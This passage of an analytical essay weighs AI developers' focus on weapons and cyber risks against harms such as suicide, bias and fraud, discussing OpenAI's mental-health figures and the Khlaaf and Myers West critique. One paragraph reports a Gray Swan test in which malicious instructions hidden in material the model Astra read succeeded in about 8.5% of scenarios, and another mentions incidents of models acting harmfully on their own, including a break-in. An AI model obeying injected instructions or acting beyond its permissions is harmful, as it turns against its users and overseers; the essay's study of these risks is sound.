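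A share of 0.15% is 1,500 people per million users each week. OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to count. Suppose 15 in every 10,000 users show signs of suicidal intent. A detector that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 115 people, of whom about 100 would be false alarms. OpenAI's detector may be better or worse, but small errors can change the estimate a lot.

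The figures also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many users who mentioned suicide were presumably already in distress, and a good answer may help them. The harm depends on how often the model answers badly. OpenAI estimated that its recent changes had cut the rate of poor answers in real conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it gave no absolute rate. The 91% in the table comes from conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to go wrong.

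Even with these caveats, OpenAI can observe users in danger every week and measure how its model treats them, whereas its "High" rating for biology is a precaution against something that nobody has recorded. Yet OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests only in October 2025, nearly two years after it had set thresholds for biology. That August, it had called these subjects "particularly challenging to measure", partly because such conversations were rare.

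OpenAI's own criteria for headline categories give some support for leaving suicide out, though it meets some of them. A death is irreversible, and bad advice could plausibly lead to one. The company can also measure the quality of answers, although the clinicians who rated them agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. But nobody has shown that a chatbot's bad answers could cause deaths on the scale that OpenAI requires. The company also requires the danger to be new, and this one isn't clearly new because harmful advice about suicide was available online before ChatGPT. In biology, however, the company treats a similar lack of proof as a reason for extra safeguards before release.

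### Whose harms count?

Critics argue that the focus on security narrowed whose harms count. They say developers treat uncertainty as a reason for caution mainly in their most prominent risk categories, which governments and companies chose largely because a single event could kill many people or threaten national security. Discrimination, fraud and emotional distress usually hurt people one at a time, so they seldom qualify however many victims there are. The critics conclude that the people most exposed to these harms get less protection.

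The first step fits OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5. The second is clearly true of the California and New York laws, which count deaths together only if they result from a single incident, and so would exclude even a thousand separate suicides. OpenAI's 2025 framework is less strict because it does not require the deaths to happen together.

The third step relies on an old distinction in safety engineering, which *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) applies to AI. "Societal risk" is the chance of an event that kills many people, and "individual risk" is the chance that any one person will die in a given year. (The White House used "societal risks" in a quite different sense.) Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, thought that armed forces and autocratic governments gave too much weight to societal risk, while democracies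 used both measures. By Starr's standard, the headline categories are weighted heavily towards societal risk.

The conclusion is too strong, though, because OpenAI directs people in distress to crisis lines, sends some sensitive conversations to safer models and restricts what teenagers can see. These users have protections, but they lack a published level of performance that a model must reach before it goes on sale.

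### Reasons for treating the harms differently

Defenders of the focus usually start with severity and irreversibility. Irreversibility alone doesn't justify stricter treatment of epidemics than of suicides, since both kinds of death are final. But a company can learn from its mistakes with individual users and correct them. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it worked with more than 170 mental-health experts and updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, two months after launching GPT-5. An update cannot stop an epidemic that has already begun, which is a good reason to be stricter about biology before release.

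Being able to correct a model after release is a weaker reason to have no published standard for emotional harm, because people who use the model before the correction are still harmed. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT had failed to block some content, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious it was. OpenAI also found that its safeguards could break down in long conversations. More testing of long conversations before release might have caught some of these failures.

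Another reply is that other institutions already deal with ordinary harms. A cheated customer can complain to a consumer regulator, and civil-rights law still applies to an employer who uses a biased model. California and New York also require operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Courts can do little about a pandemic once it has happened, so prevention matters more for that kind of harm.

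Existing law works better against fraud than against bias. Someone who loses money to a scam usually finds out, but a rejected job applicant cannot see how the model treated everyone else. It has also not led developers to publish much about bias. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that companies often run social-impact tests only if the results help sell the product, affect business measures "or if regulation forces us". That is one person's account, but it suggests that a specific duty to test would lead to more testing than a general right to sue.

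Government testers also have reason to focus on weapons, at least nuclear ones, because testing for those risks requires secret expertise. Universities and nonprofits can test a model for bias without a security clearance, and outside evaluators' high scores suggest that they do so thoroughly. However, most of their reports come out after the model does, too late to affect the decision to release it. They also depend on developers for some facts, such as how much energy training used or how the company treated the workers who labelled its data. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the labour behind data and content moderation. If governments test for weapons risks and outside researchers study other harms, some gaps therefore remain that only developers can fill.

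### Does weapons testing weaken other safety standards?

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, also make a broader argument against the way developers test for dangerous capabilities. One might expect them to object that military standards are too lax for civilian products. They argue almost the opposite, that AI companies' tests are displacing stricter standards that the armed forces and nuclear industry already had. Their argument runs as follows:

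1. Society must decide how much risk it will accept before engineers can show that a system is safe enough.
2. AI developers have skipped that step and set their own thresholds, based on what a model can do in general.
3. Armed forces are beginning to accept such tests in place of checks on a particular system doing a particular job.
4. Military and civilian standards influence each other, so weaker checks could spread to policing, energy and border control.

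The first premise has a good historical basis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people and a design target of 0.1. Engineers also grade safety systems by how often they fail when needed. Systems at the highest level fail between one time in 100,000 and one in 10,000, compared with between one in 100 and one in 10 at the lowest.

Developers' thresholds contain no comparable figures for acceptable failure. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the model Astra was reading. Given 15 attempts at each scenario, they succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, which would be in the range of the lowest safety grade. This is only a rough indication of the gap, because Gray Swan chose difficult attacks and a safety grade describes ordinary operation.

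The second premise is also largely right. After Khlaaf and Myers West wrote, California's legislature set its own definition of catastrophic risk, but it left companies to choose their capability thresholds. But Khlaaf and Myers West accept that a public process for agreeing on tolerable risk can take years or decades, by which time the models would have changed many times.

The third premise has less support. The main American example for it is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that examined military uses of large models and evaluated their general capabilities. Its work led to a new unit for rapid experiments, but few details of that unit's testing methods are public, so it is hard to say whether the unit has given up older checks. The fourth premise is a prediction that depends on the third.

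Even if all four are true, the argument counts against treating a good result on a virology test as proof that the model is safe for other purposes, not against testing whether a chatbot can help someone make a virus. Khlaaf and Myers West cite the Israeli military's use of general models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, despite the models' known weaknesses in Arabic. A virology test would not reveal a mistranslation that led to an attack on the wrong person. To find such errors, someone would have to test the translation system on the kind of messages it will receive.

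In 2025 they described the idea that models might act harmfully on their own as speculative, which is hard to maintain after the break-in at Hugging Face and AISI's own incident. But both incidents support their call for ordinary safety engineering, since better isolation of the test systems could have prevented the harm whatever the models tried to do.

### Did weapons testing crowd out other work?

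Weapons testing crowded out other work only if developers and governments would otherwise have done more about bias, fraud or emotional harm. The fall in bias reporting doesn't show that they would have. Better evidence would be staff or money moving from those subjects to weapons testing, or a programme that closed to make room for it. Without such records, one could check whether reporting fell most at the companies that do the most weapons testing, and in the subjects that need the same staff.

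The declines at Meta, Google and Anthropic fit the crowding-out explanation, because all three have safety frameworks that cover weapons. But reporting on environmental costs fell much further, from an average of 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Moving staff to weapons testing probably doesn't explain that fall, because specialists in viruses or hacking would not have been measuring electricity use. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that companies kept quiet about the environment because they did not want to look bad.

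Interviewees gave similar explanations for the decline in bias reporting. One developer said that bias was not a priority and that "given the current political climate" the company downplayed it. Another interviewee thought bias depended too much on context for good tests to exist. A nonprofit developer mentioned a lack of research staff, which is closer to crowding out, but did not say that staff had moved to weapons testing. Reuel and colleagues interviewed only ten people and excluded joint evaluations on subjects such as biosecurity from their data, so they could not compare the growth of weapons testing with the decline in bias reporting.

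OpenAI's work on mental health is evidence against the idea that focusing on CBRN and cyber risks crowds out work on other harms. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported in September that more than 90 physicians in 30 countries would advise the company and help evaluate its models. By late October the network had grown to nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. OpenAI had first applied its "High" safeguards for biology shortly before this, so a wealthy company could evidently expand both kinds of work at once, though smaller developers may have to choose between them.

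Britain is the clearest case of a government dropping a subject, because ministers ruled out bias as a focus when they renamed the AI Security Institute. That was a decision about the institute's purpose, and ministers did not say they needed the money for weapons tests. The institute has also worked on subjects other than weapons and hacking, and took part in a study of AI persuasion in 2026. In the United States, the Trump administration dropped bias from its testing centre's stated tasks but also let the White House biosecurity team shrink. If weapons work had been taking resources from work on bias, that team should have grown. Political opposition to work on bias explains both countries' decisions better than a shortage of money does.

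The stronger complaint is about what happens after the tests. OpenAI could publish its "safety bar" for self-harm and similar subjects, and say what it would do if a model fell below that bar, without reducing its work on biology or hacking.
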